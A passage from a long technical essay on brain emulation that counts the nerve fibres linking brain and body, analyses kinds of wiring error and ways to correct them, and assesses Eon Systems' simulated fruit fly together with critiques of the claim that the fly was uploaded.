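The optic nerve, which carries signals from the retina, is the most studied. *Nerve fibre organisation in the human optic nerve and chiasm* (Pawar, Booth and colleagues, 2024) pooled 221 measurements from 21 publications and found a mean of 1.023 million fibres per nerve. The lowest counts, around 400,000, are mostly from the nineteenth century, but even counts since 1980 range from 520,000 to 1.68 million. Some of this variation is measurement error, since fibres break down in the hours after death and tissue shrinks during preparation. Ageing may remove about 3,400 fibres a year, which is too few to explain the rest. People may already have different numbers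 of fibres at birth. A fetus has about 3.7 million fibres in each optic nerve at 16 to 17 weeks and loses more than 70% of them by week 29.

So no standard interface would fit every brain, because a virtual eye built for one person's brain could have half a million fibres too many for another's.

The fibres for hearing belong to nerve cells in the cochlea, and researchers usually count the cells instead. *A biomarker framework for auditory system aging* gives 30,000 to 40,000 cells per ear in young people and fewer than 20,000 at ages 81 to 90. *Cochlear Implantation in Patients with Neurofibromatosis Type 2* cites a mean of 27,304 for people with normal hearing and 15,463 for people with hearing loss. Each ear has about a thirtieth as many fibres as each eye. For balance, *Numerical Analysis of the Vestibular Nerve in Man* (Bergström, 1972) reports 18,773 to 20,212 fibres in young children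 and about 40% fewer in old people, based on 11 nerves. It counts only fibres with myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals.

Counts of the vagus nerve depend heavily on whether they include fibres without myelin, which are too thin for light microscopes to pick out. Havton, Biscola and colleagues (2021), in *Human organ donor-derived vagus nerve biopsies allow for well-preserved ultrastructure*, immediately preserved samples from organ donors because these fibres decay quickly. With an electron microscope, they found a mean of 112,000 fibres per nerve in the neck, 80% of them without myelin. The seven nerves ranged from 42,285 to 173,184 fibres, and all four from the right side had more than any of the three from the left. Each total was extrapolated from a small area of one bundle, so part of the fourfold spread could be sampling error.

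Motor nerves are smaller, but the counts disagree just as much. The abducens nerve turns the eye outwards. Bach, Schmeisser and Schumann (2025), in *Morphometric analysis of the abducens nerve in the petroclival region*, counted fibres by hand in 24 nerves from 12 donors and found a mean of 4,688. Earlier studies, going back to 1845, gave averages from 1,200 to 7,220. The counts differ partly because some stains miss thin fibres and partly because fibres branch on their way to the muscle. In one man, the nerve had 3,862 fibres near the brain and 4,698 near the eye.

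Some fibres also join a nerve after it has left the brain. Tereshenko, Maierhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Axonal mapping of the motor cranial nerves*, used antibodies to tell motor fibres from others in six donors. They found 11,778 fibres in the main trunk of the facial nerve, of which only 78% were motor fibres, and 17,356 in the hypoglossal nerve, which moves the tongue, of which only 72% were. Most of the others were sympathetic fibres, which help control involuntary functions and come from nerve cells outside the brain. *Microanatomic analyses of extratemporal facial nerve and its branches* gives similar totals of 13,074 and 14,772 for the same two nerves. All four totals are somewhat too high for an emulation that ends at the brainstem.

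The trigeminal nerve carries sensation from the face, teeth and mouth. *Neural Basis of Etiopathogenesis and Treatment of Cervicogenic Orofacial Pain* reports that it has about 180,000 fibres.

### Smell, the spinal cord and the total

The fibre counts for smell and the spinal cord are the most uncertain. The olfactory nerve consists of the smell receptor cells' own fibres, which pass through small holes in the skull. Common estimates for both sides together range from 6 million to more than 10 million fibres, which could be more than all the other pathways combined. But people have only about 350 working types of smell receptor, and fibres of the same type converge on the same few spots in the brain. A body model could probably drive all the fibres of one type together, so it makes sense to list smell separately.

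Textbooks give about a million fibres for each of the two corticospinal tracts, which carry movement commands from the cortex down the spinal cord. No equally good total exists for the tracts that carry touch, pain and limb position up to the brain, or for the smaller tracts that run down from it. The table's figure for all of these together is another million, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

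| Pathway | Fibres per side | Range | Both sides | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optic | 1,023,000 | 400,000 to 1,680,000 | 2,050,000 | Stained sections; Pawar and colleagues |
| Trigeminal | 180,000 | unknown | 360,000 | Round figure; *Neural Basis of Etiopathogenesis and Treatment of Cervicogenic Orofacial Pain* |
| Vagus | 112,000 | 42,000 to 173,000 | 220,000 | Electron microscopy; Havton and colleagues |
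| Cochlear | 30,000 | under 20,000 to 40,000 | 60,000 | Cell counts; *A biomarker framework for auditory system aging* |
| Vestibular | 20,000 | about 40% fewer in old age | 40,000 | Myelinated fibres only; Bergström |
| Hypoglossal | 16,000 | means of 14,772 and 17,356 | 32,000 | Stained sections; Tereshenko and colleagues and *Microanatomic analyses of extratemporal facial nerve and its branches* |
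| Facial | 12,500 | means of 11,778 and 13,074 | 25,000 | The same two sources |
| Abducens | 4,700 | 2,800 to 6,842 | 9,000 | Hand counts; Bach and colleagues |
| Four other cranial pairs | | | 100,000 | Rough allowance |
| Corticospinal tracts | 1,000,000 | unknown | 2,000,000 | Textbook figure |
| Other spinal tracts | 500,000 | a factor of two | 1,000,000 | Rough allowance |
| Total without smell | | | 5,900,000 | |
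| Olfactory | 3 to 5 million or more | | 6 to 10 million or more | Common estimates |

A reasonable range is five to seven million fibres, since the spinal cord count is uncertain and people's eyes differ. With 86 billion neurons in the brain, that is about one fibre for every 12,000 to 17,000 neurons. If smell adds another ten million fibres, the ratio is closer to 1 in 5,000.

### Why neurons are the right comparison

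The number of fibres is best compared with the number of neurons in the brain, because each fibre is the output line of one neuron and usually ends in many synapses. Enthusiasts sometimes compare it with the number of synapses, which makes the interface look at least a thousand times smaller than it is. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, so six million fibres is only one for every 17 million to 170 million synapses.

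The comparison also works if both sides are in synapses. If each incoming fibre makes about as many synapses as an average neuron in the brain, that number cancels out:

$$\frac{6\times10^{6}\times 1{,}000}{86\times10^{9}\times 1{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{14{,}000}.$$

Even the ratio of fibres to neurons makes the interface look a little smaller than it should. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are very small cells packed into a repetitive circuit. If only neurons outside the cerebellum are counted, there is roughly one fibre entering or leaving the brain for every 3,000 neurons.

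### Where to cut

Builders can choose where the emulation ends and the body model begins. If they place that boundary further inward, fewer connections often cross it, but each one is harder to understand.

In each retina, about 100 million light-sensitive cells feed a network of other cells, which feed the million cells whose fibres form the optic nerve (Moravec, 1989, *After Life*). The retina does a lot of processing before a signal reaches the nerve, so one fibre might respond to a small bright spot and another to movement across a patch of the image.

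If the builders cut at the optic nerves, they have two million fibres to connect. They also need software that does the retina's work, and must know which of its results each fibre carries. Moravec estimated that matching one retina's work would take a billion computer instructions per second, which required a supercomputer in 1989 but is trivial for computers now.

Cutting at the light-sensitive cells instead gives 200 million visual connections. This raises the total number of connections about thirty-five-fold, to one for every 420 neurons. But each visual connection needs only the brightness of one kind of light at one point in the image, which a camera can supply. Somebody would also have to scan and emulate both retinas. That is probably worthwhile, since the retinas are tiny beside the brain and the scan would show where each light-sensitive cell sits. So this cut may well be easier,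 even with a hundred times more connections for vision.

The spinal cord involves a similar choice. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that it weighs only 2.5% as much as the brain and has about 13.5 million neurons, so including it adds very little to the scan or the simulation. Leaving it out would lose some of a person's control over their body, because neurons in the cord learn and its circuits for standing and stepping are very flexible. An emulation might need months to adapt to somebody else's cord, and its body would be essentially paralysed during that time.

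A cut beyond the cord also makes the outputs easier to interpret. A motor neuron in the cord makes a particular group of muscle fibres contract when it fires, whereas the effect of a fibre in the corticospinal tract depends on what the cord's circuits are doing at the time. The number of connections hardly changes, since the cord has perhaps a few hundred thousand motor fibres going to the body and several times as many sensory fibres coming in. But whoever preserves the brain must also preserve the cord, so the decision has to come before any work on the emulation.

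### How much information the fibres carry

The amount of information passing through the fibres depends on their number and on how much each one carries. Moravec estimated that each optic nerve fibre delivers about ten results of the retina's calculations per second, or ten million per second for each eye. One result need not equal one bit.

In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a whole retina, with about 100,000 output cells, sends roughly 875,000 bits per second. A human retina has about ten times as many output cells, so it would send around ten million bits per second. These figures measure how much information the spikes carry about the image on the retina, whether or not the brain uses that information.

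In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) instead estimated the rate from behaviour, at about ten bits per second. A very good typist types 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for other skilled tasks. Their figure measures how fast a person chooses between actions that matter for the task, and leaves out most of the detail of the movements, such as the exact path of each finger.

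So one eye takes in about a million times more information than the whole person puts out. For an emulation's output, a text channel would be enough for much of what people want to express, which supports Hanson's idea that uploads could write novels with very crude bodies. The inputs may need more than ten bits per second, because the typist is picking out a few useful bits from millions, and a body model can't predict which ones the brain will use.

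Information rates also cannot detect mis-wiring. Let $S$ be the scene in front of the eye, $R$ the activity of all the fibres, and $\pi$ any fixed reshuffling of them. The information that the fibres carry about the scene is the same before and after:

$$I(S;\pi(R)) = I(S;R).$$

Shuffling the fibres of the optic nerve would lose no information, because anyone who knew how they were shuffled could undo it. A completely scrambled nerve would still carry ten million bits per second, but the brain would have to work out what they meant.

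### Signals in the blood

Some signals, including hormones, glucose and immune signals, reach the brain through the blood instead of through fibres. Temperature also changes how fast neurons work, and a high fever can cause delirium.

Temperature is easy to simulate because it can be held at 37 °C. For the other signals, Sandberg and Bostrom relied on their count of at most 2,500 mostly slow-changing compounds, and noted that the model needs to include only those that pass from the blood into the brain. People are unaware of most of these signals until they affect a region such as the hypothalamus and cause hunger or thirst. By 2008, simple models could reproduce blood oxygen accurately, which might be enough to link physical effort to the state of the brain.

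The estimate of 2,500 compounds now looks far too low. One of its sources, the Human Metabolome Database, had more than 200,000 entries by 2022. Many of these are predictions that nobody has detected in a human body, and others come from food or drugs, so the model need not be a hundred times larger. But it's no longer safe to assume that the original list covers everything that matters.

Some body chemistry acts quickly. In 2018 Kaelberer and colleagues, in *A gut-brain neural circuit for nutrient sensory transduction*, found that some sensor cells in the gut of mice form synapses with the vagus and signal the presence of sugar within milliseconds. Havton and colleagues note that stimulating the vagus may also reduce the production of cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. A realistic body model would therefore need an immune system that both responds to the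 brain and sends signals to it.

A body model can supply the level of a hormone, but the bigger problem is representing what that hormone does to each kind of neuron. A level 4 model contains only spiking neurons and their synapses, so it has nothing for the hormone to act on. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to other signals, and expected researchers to find more. They thought an emulation would probably need all of these interactions, which affect mood, learning and consciousness. They called modelling them a sizeable challenge. Their optimism about body chemistry is reasonable if it covers only keeping the blood within normal limits, and not making the brain respond to that blood correctly.

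### Whether a small interface is an easy one

For a computer, six million fibres is very little. If each carried ten spikes per second, the body model would have to handle 60 million spikes per second, which is negligible beside the $10^{19}$ operations per second that a level 4 brain needs. Even the list of which signal goes on which fibre would be short. A million signals can be matched to a million fibres in $N!$ ways, where $N = 10^6$, so choosing one of them takes

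$$\log_2(N!)\approx N(\log_2 N-1.44)\approx 1.85\times10^{7}\ \text{bits},$$

or about 2.3 megabytes for one optic nerve. That is the size of a photograph.

The hard part is finding out what belongs on the list, and the fibre count gives only a rough idea of how much work that would take. If an expert needed ten hours per fibre, six million fibres would take 60 million hours. That is 0.3% of the 20 billion hours it would take to proofread a human brain at PATHFINDER's speed. On these numbers, supporters of emulation are right that the interface is a small part of the job.

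But software will have to do nearly all of that proofreading, and then the 60 million hours of work on the interface could be the largest task left. Software can take over that work too only if a scan contains enough information to identify each fibre. Without that information, having few fibres to identify doesn't help much.

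## Matching each fibre to a sensor or a muscle

To connect a fibre properly, the builders of an emulation need to know which sense or muscle it serves, which point on the retina, skin or muscle it corresponds to, and what code it uses. For an incoming fibre, the code is the rule that turns a stimulus into spikes, and for an outgoing one, it is the rule that turns spikes into muscle force. One touch fibre might fire faster the harder something presses on the skin, while the fibre beside it fires only when the pressure changes. A scan of the brain alone gives good evidence about the sense and the rough position, but only indirect evidence about the code.

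### What a scan can show

A fibre's route is the easiest clue to what it connects to. Each cranial nerve joins the brain at its own place, so the optic nerve is easy to tell from the nerve from the ear. Position helps even inside a mixed bundle. *Comparative connectomics of the descending and ascending neurons of the Drosophila nervous* reports that in the fly's neck, fibres that carry commands down from the brain run nearer the back, and fibres that carry processed signals up to it run nearer the belly. Fibres that come straight from the sense organs run in a few separate bundles.

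Tracing an optic fibre to its end also shows which eye it came from, roughly which part of the picture it carries, and something about what it responds to. Most human optic fibres end in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, where each eye has its own layers. Neighbouring fibres within a layer serve neighbouring points on the retina, and different kinds of retinal cell favour different layers.

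Preparing a fly's nervous system for scanning usually cuts off most of the sensory neurons, so the map contains fibres that start at a severed end, as an emulated brain would. In *Peripheral anatomy and central connectivity of proprioceptive sensory neurons in the Drosophila*, Lesser, Moussa and Tuthill (2026) traced all 490 sensory fibres in one wing nerve and tried to identify the kind of sensor each came from. They recognised 364 as bristle fibres from their paths through the nerve cord and identified another 64 from published pictures of dyed neurons. For the remaining 62, they searched a library of fly strains in which only a few neurons carry a visible label, chose strains whose labelled fibres had the right shape, and looked at the wing to see where those neurons began. They identified 50 this way, which brought the total to about 98% of the fibres.

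Labelling a fibre "bristle" identifies the type of sensor but not which of several hundred bristles the fibre serves. One organ at the base of the wing has about 14 sensory neurons, but Lesser and colleagues found only nine fibres that matched it. They also found that adjacent strain sensors on the wing can have fibres with different shapes and targets, so an engineer can't assume that neighbouring sensors always connect to neighbouring parts of the nervous system.

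A human version would be harder. The fly's sensory fibres look much the same from one fly to the next, and researchers can breed flies with labelled neurons, which they can't do with people. Researchers can use a fine needle to record from a fibre in an awake volunteer's arm and find the patch of skin that triggers it, but only one fibre at a time. These recordings could produce a catalogue of fibre types, but not a map of where each fibre begins on another person's body.

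If the scan leaves out the eyes, nerves and muscles, the most serious gap is in the code that relates each fibre's signals to a stimulus or a movement. A fibre's type suggests what it responds to, but how strongly it responds depends on cells in the retina or skin. One motor neuron may control a handful of muscle fibres in an eye muscle or more than a thousand in the calf, depending on branches inside the muscle that the scan would miss. Builders would have to start with typical values for each fibre type and adjust them later.

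### Kinds of wiring error

Suppose a million optic fibres form a square grid, 1,000 on a side. The table lists the ways builders could misconnect them and how much information it would take to correct each error.

| Error | What happens | Bits needed to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift or stretch | The whole picture moves or changes size | About 40 |
| Mirror reversal | Left and right trade places | 1 |
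| Swapped neighbours | Some adjacent pairs trade places | Up to 500,000 |
| Local jitter | Each fibre lands somewhere among its ten nearest places | Up to 3.3 million |
| Random permutation | Any fibre can land anywhere | 18.5 million |
| Wrong sense | Whole nerves go to the wrong organs | Under 80 |
| Wrong gain or timing | Signals are too strong, too weak, early or late | A few hundred to 16 million |

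A shift takes about 10 bits for each direction, since $\log_2 1{,}000\approx 10$, and a stretch takes the same again. Swapped neighbours need one yes-or-no answer for each of 500,000 pairs. For jitter, each fibre has ten possible places:

$$10^6\times\log_2 10\approx 3.3\times10^6\ \text{bits}.$$

This is an upper limit, because it ignores that two fibres can't share a place. If the jitter only shuffles fibres within separate groups of ten, the figure falls to $10^5\times\log_2(10!)\approx 2.2\times10^6$. A random permutation of all million fibres needs $\log_2(10^6!)\approx 1.85\times10^7$ bits, or 18.5 per fibre. The 24 cranial nerves can be mixed up as whole nerves in at most $24!$ ways, which takes 79 bits to specify. The number of bits needed to correct gain and timing depends on whether fibres share the same errors. At 8 bits for each setting, correcting a million fibres separately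 takes 16 million bits, but if the errors are the same within each of 20 fibre types, it takes only 320.

The number of bits is a poor guide to how bad an error looks. Jitter needs nearly a fifth as much information as a random permutation, but it moves each fibre by only a place or two and slightly blurs the picture. A random permutation moves the average fibre about 520 places and turns the picture into noise. Millions of small gain errors would leave the picture blotchy but still recognisable.

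The number of bits matters more for how long a repair takes. If engineers had only the emulated person's answers to questions, they would get ten bits per second, the rate Zheng and Meister estimated for human behaviour. At that rate, a shift would take at least four seconds to correct, jitter nearly four days, and a random permutation three weeks without a break. Real questioning would be far less efficient.

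Experiments on living brains tend to test one kind of error at a time. Cochlear implants mostly shift the frequency map, and surgically rotating an animal's eye rotates the whole image. Only experiments that scrambled the decoders of brain–computer interfaces have come close to testing a random permutation, and they used far fewer than a million signals. Adapting to a shift solves a 40-bit problem, which is weak evidence that anyone could solve one of 18.5 million bits.

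### Recovering the layout from the signals

Plasticity is not the only hope for a scrambled nerve, because software can sometimes unscramble it first. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so neighbouring light sensors produce similar signals. If $x_i(t)$ is the signal on fibre $i$ at time $t$, the average difference between two fibres over $T$ moments is

$$d_{ij}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|x_i(t)-x_j(t)|.$$

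Take four sensors in a row, connected to fibres A, B, C and D in an unknown order, with these average differences:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

B and C differ most, so they belong at the two ends. D is closer to B, and A is closer to C, so the order must be B, D, A, C or the reverse. Both orders fit the table perfectly, and no amount of further data of this kind would show which is right.

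*Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (Pierce and Kuipers, 1997) applied this method to a simulated robot whose control program had no information about what its 29 input channels measured. Twenty-four were distance sensors arranged in a ring, one of them broken, and the others were a battery gauge and a four-part compass. The program drove the robot at random for five minutes, with a new command every second, and compared 3,000 sets of readings. It grouped the 23 working distance sensors together and arranged them in a ring, with a gap where the broken one belonged. With a different simulated robot, it recovered the layout of a 5 × 5 grid of light sensors that moved over a photograph. It left the battery and compass channels ungrouped because no other channel behaved like them. The same problem would arise in an emulation with any isolated signal, such as one from a rare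 kind of sensor in the gut.

These simulated sensors had no noise. *Discrete camera calibration from pixel streams* (Grossmann, Gaspar and Orabona, 2010) used real images, taking individual pixels from a panoramic camera carried around a room for about five minutes. It estimated the angle between two pixels well up to about five degrees. Larger angles came out too small, and the errors grew quickly. So the signals show clearly which sensors are close together, but show the overall shape only roughly. This would still be a large improvement for an emulation, because its sensor map would be stretched and slightly jittered instead of randomly permuted. *Calibration by Correlation Using Metric Embedding from Nonmetric Similarities* (Censi and Scaramuzza, 2013) later calibrated several kinds of camera by waving them around, with results comparable to those of standard methods.

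The retina adds a complication that cameras lack. Some of its output cells fire when the light brightens and others when it dims, so two fibres from the same spot can carry opposite signals. A measure based on ordinary correlation would place them far apart. Grossmann and colleagues also tested a measure called information distance,

$$d(x,y)=H(x|y)+H(y|x),$$

where $H(x|y)$ is the uncertainty that remains about signal $x$ once $y$ is known. It is zero whenever each signal determines the other, even if one rises as the other falls, so it should cope better with such pairs. Neither measure would reveal a wrong gain, because making one signal twice as strong changes neither of them.

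### Left, right and the wrong side of the nerve

In two dimensions, the method can't determine how the picture is rotated or whether it is a mirror image. A mirrored map is internally consistent, so it takes a known asymmetry to expose the mistake. This happened with the FlyWire map of a fruit fly's brain, where a structure that is normally about four times larger on the right was larger on the left. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* reports that the team compared the original tissue slices with the electron microscope images and found that somebody had flipped left and right during imaging. By then so much other data depended on the images that the team thought it impractical to correct them.

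For an eye, the blind spot would fix the picture's rotation, because the optic nerve leaves the retina on the side nearer the nose. The picture could still be flipped top to bottom, but the fact that light mostly comes from above could settle that.

Movement provides another check. In *Discovering space* (2018), a simulated agent with a sensor on an arm learns which of its own movements cancel out changes in its surroundings, and uses this to work out how the sensor's possible positions are arranged. If builders know which command turns an emulation's eye to the right, they can check that the picture slides to the left. But if they have mirrored both the eye muscles and the retina, the picture will still slide to the left, and the errors will go unnoticed until the emulation tries to read.

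A more basic difficulty is that these methods find the layout of the sensors, which the builders of an emulation already know for their camera. They don't know the layout of the brain's fibres, and they can't find it by comparing the camera's signals with each other. They would need signals that the original eye sent down the original fibres. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest recording normal activity along nerves with large electrode arrays, so that engineers can test a body model against it. Such recordings would also reveal the layout and much of the code, but nobody can record from a million fibres in a living person's optic nerve.

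The wiring diagram might substitute for the missing signals. Two fibres that serve neighbouring points should often connect to the same neurons, so software could place fibres close together if they share many targets. Lesser and colleagues used a similar score, which equals 1 when two fibres contact the same partners in the same proportions, and found that fibres with similar scores had similar shapes. They were sorting fibres into types, which is easier than placing them on a map. Still, a fibre's physical position in the thalamus narrows down its place on the map, and shared targets could narrow it further. I therefore expect a well-scanned visual system to have jitter and gain errors rather than something close to a random permutation.

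Outgoing fibres need a different approach. Pierce and Kuipers' program sent out test commands and used the resulting changes in the view to work out that the robot's two motors let it turn and advance. An emulation's builders already know what each artificial muscle does, but not which fibres should control it. They would have to ask the emulated person to try to bend a finger, for example, and see which fibres fire, much as researchers calibrate the decoder of a brain–computer interface.

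### Somebody else's spinal cord

If the scan includes only the brain, the fibres to and from the spinal cord end at a cut, and something has to replace the cord. Sandberg and Bostrom raise the possibility of scanning one cord and attaching a copy of it to every emulated brain. But neurons in the cord learn, so the copy would have the habits of the person it was scanned from and lack those of the person whose brain was emulated. People traditionally thought of the cord as a cable with a few standard reflexes, and if that were true, a shared copy would work well.

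The builders would also have to match each of the million fibres in each corticospinal tract to cells in the borrowed cord. *Comparative connectomics of the descending and ascending neurons of the Drosophila nervous system* did something similar for flies, matching the neurons that run through the neck across three scans, one of a brain and two of nerve cords. The counts differed slightly between scans, with 1,315 to 1,347 neurons running down and 1,733 to 1,865 running up, but the neurons' shapes were distinctive enough to match them in pairs or small groups. Nobody has found individually recognisable neurons in the human corticospinal tract, so a generic human cord would probably start out with many fibres attached to roughly the right region but the wrong cells.

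Such errors would affect most movements. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output in the Drosophila* reports that neurons from the fly's brain seldom connect directly to motor neurons. Their commands pass through the cord's circuits first.

Sandberg and Bostrom base their estimate of months of near-paralysis on the time people spend in rehabilitation. The comparison is loose, since patients relearn movements with their own damaged cord, while an emulation would have an intact cord that it had never used. The months are also measured in the emulation's subjective time. Three months of practice would take seven and a half years at a thirtieth of normal speed, about the pace of the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, and nine days at ten times normal speed. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that paralysis need not threaten personal identity, because people with spinal injuries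 remain themselves. But it would make an emulation much less useful, and it could hold back work on animals, which researchers have to judge mostly by their movements.

Scanning the person's own cord avoids most of this, and its 13.5 million neurons would hardly enlarge the simulation, even if the true count were ten times higher. Weight is a better guide than neuron count to the work of scanning. The cord weighs 2.5% as much as the brain, so it would add about 500 million hours of proofreading at PATHFINDER's pace. That is a small share of the total proofreading, but eight times the 60 million hours that experts might need to identify every fibre. Scanning the cord is therefore the better choice only if software does nearly all the tracing, but mapping the brain would require such software anyway.

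*Mapping the fly nerve cord* describes a wiring diagram of all 23,000 neurons in a male fly's nerve cord, from the fibres that come in from the brain to the motor neurons. In a human cord, the motor neurons for one muscle sit together in a column, so their positions in a scan would largely show which muscle each one serves. Existing data on the human cord are mostly about cell types. *A cellular taxonomy of the adult human spinal cord* (2023) sorts the cord's neurons into 35 clusters by the genes they use, which would help someone model the cells but doesn't show how they connect.

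Sandberg and Bostrom have a similar concern about the retina and the autonomic ganglia, clusters of neurons outside the brain and cord that help control organs such as the heart. The ganglia are scattered through the body, so collecting them would take much more work than keeping the cord.

### Virtual and robotic bodies

Wiring errors are easier to find in a virtual body than in a robot. Engineers can give a virtual body one sensor for every fibre, stop it, change a connection, and replay exactly the same touch or sound. A robot has only the sensors its builders could fit, and it never meets quite the same situation twice. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to find faults in a brain model by comparing its behaviour with the original animal's. A mis-wired body would also produce strange behaviour, so testers need some way to tell faults in the body's wiring from faults in the brain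 model.

Computing power is no obstacle. Sandberg and Bostrom scaled up a simulation of 30 arm muscles to estimate that a whole body with soft tissue would take around $10^{14}$ operations per second, and they cite an estimate of up to $10^{15}$ for photorealistic vision. The total is about a thousandth of their published figure of $10^{18}$ for a human brain at level 4, and a ten-thousandth of the recomputed $10^{19}$.

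Speed is a stronger reason to start with a virtual body. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table. If an emulation controlled a robot but ran 120 times slower than real time, as the Fudan University simulation did, the cup would seem to it to hit the floor in about 3 milliseconds, before a signal from the eye could reach the cortex. With a virtual body, engineers can avoid this problem by slowing the virtual world to match the emulation.

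The computer need not be inside the robot, as Sandberg and Bostrom note, but even an emulation that runs at normal speed has to allow for the delay that distance adds. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a computer in the same city adds almost no delay, but a round trip through 10,000 kilometres of optical cable takes about a tenth of a second. For an implant that links a living brain to an emulation, Serruya (2017), in *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation*, proposes counting spikes over windows of 50 to 100 milliseconds, ideally with no further delay. He expects longer windows to make the link much less useful, and thinks shorter ones might help in areas that handle the first stages of sensing. Hearing needs more precision, since people locate sounds partly by differences of less than a millisecond in when a sound reaches each ear.

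Signals take time to travel through a real body, and the brain has learned to expect these delays. A fast fibre carries a signal one metre in about 10 milliseconds, while the slowest pain fibres take around a second. Builders who left these delays out would give every fibre a timing error, with the largest errors in the feet. They can set each delay to its natural value in a virtual body, but in a robot they can only hold back signals that arrive too early and cannot correct late ones.

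## A simulated fly brain connected to a simulated body

The fruit fly is the most complex animal with a complete wiring map, and researchers have also built detailed simulations of its body. It therefore offers a practical test of how hard it is to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco brain emulation company, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats, apparently under the control of a simulated brain. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the claim. Neuroscientists objected to it, mostly disputing how much of the behaviour came from the brain model and how much from the software that moved the body.

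### The brain model and its 91%

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the brain model that Eon used, the Berkeley model whose simulated taste neurons set off the feeding circuit. Philip Shiu later became Eon's head of engineering.

Every neuron in the model follows the same rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises with excitatory input, falls with inhibitory input, and leaks back to rest over about 20 milliseconds. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike in neuron $j$ gives neuron $i$ a brief input of size

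$$w_{ij}=s_j\,n_{ij}\times 0.275\ \text{mV},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ in the map. The sign $s_j$ is +1 or −1, depending on whether software predicts that neuron $j$ releases an excitatory or an inhibitory transmitter. The 0.275 millivolts per synapse is the only number the researchers tuned. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if spikes reach it through about 160 excitatory synapses at nearly the same moment. Nothing happens in the model until somebody stimulates it, and even strong sugar input activated only 455 of its 127,400 neurons.

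Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% matched results in real flies. Most of the predictions were about whether a particular neuron responds to a taste, or whether switching it on or off changes feeding or grooming. For 106 of them, the team activated one type of neuron at a time and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The model was right about 101 types (95%), but 92 of the 106 had no effect, so a model that always predicted "no effect" would have scored 87%. On the other 58 predictions, the model was right 84% of the time.

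These results are still impressive for a model with one adjustable number. One group of touch neurons in the antenna makes 78 synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming, yet the model predicted that the group would barely activate it, and recordings confirmed this. The connection strengths also matter. With the real strengths, sugar activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis in all 100 simulations, but with randomly shuffled strengths it did so in only one.

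*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) credited the uploaded fly with "91% behavior accuracy," but that figure is the accuracy of predictions about individual neurons in two small circuits, made before the model had a body. Eon's launch text, reposted by Human Progress as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives 95%, which happens to match the 101 correct answers out of 106. Neither number is based on comparing the virtual fly's behaviour with a real fly's.

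### From spikes to steps

Two days after the announcement, the company explained its system in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It runs in a loop:

1. An event in the virtual world activates matching sensory neurons. Sugar under a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
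3. Software reads a few output neurons. Two types, called DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and another, oDN1, controls forward speed. Others trigger grooming or feeding.
4. Controllers turn these signals into joint movements, and a physics engine moves the body for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The body is NeuroMechFly, an academic model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Its controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model only had to supply a speed and a direction. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

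A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and Eon used only a handful. Biologists had already worked out what these neurons do by activating them in living flies. Eon still had to choose how to convert between firing rates and what the body senses and does, including how fast a taste neuron should fire on contact with sugar and how sharply the body should turn for a given firing rate in the descending neuron DNa02.

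Eon set these mappings by hand, "somewhat arbitrarily" in its own words. It calls coupling the brain and body a central difficulty because running the two simulations side by side does not determine how spikes should become joint torques and leg movements. It suggests more recordings from descending neurons could help. Andregg adds that the underlying map covers only the brain, so nobody could trace the motor neurons to their muscles. Eon plans to scan the brain and body together next time.

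The company also acknowledged other gaps. The visual activity in the video was "decorative" and hardly affected what the fly did. The body had no escape behaviour, and the model had no hunger, hormones or learning. The 15-millisecond step may also be too long for some movements.

### Where the walking came from

In a real fly, roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "walk forward" into coordinated steps. Eon's system had none of these neurons. Its substitute was cruder than giving an emulated person somebody else's spinal cord, because it was not a nervous system.

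The Carboncopies Foundation argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that such a body hides the brain model's mistakes. The controllers turn noisy or badly timed signals into normal steps, so even a random number generator could make the body move like a fly. The environment was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible action at each moment. A short script could have produced a very similar video by making the fly groom when dust built up, feed when it touched sugar, and walk the rest of the time.

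The critics are right that the video is almost no evidence that a fly has been uploaded. Shiu largely concedes this in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, where he says the simulation is not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer the terms "digital twin" or "embodied model." Eon also warns in its technical post against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

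Still, it is sensible to connect imperfect parts early. Nobody knows beforehand which missing details matter, and running the complete loop between brain and body shows where the system fails. Brains tolerate much random damage, so a rough model may work better than we would expect from its errors. But this argument applies only to small, independent errors. Leaving out a chemical signal that acts across the whole brain could change behaviour completely, as small doses of some drugs do.

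### Replacing the connectome

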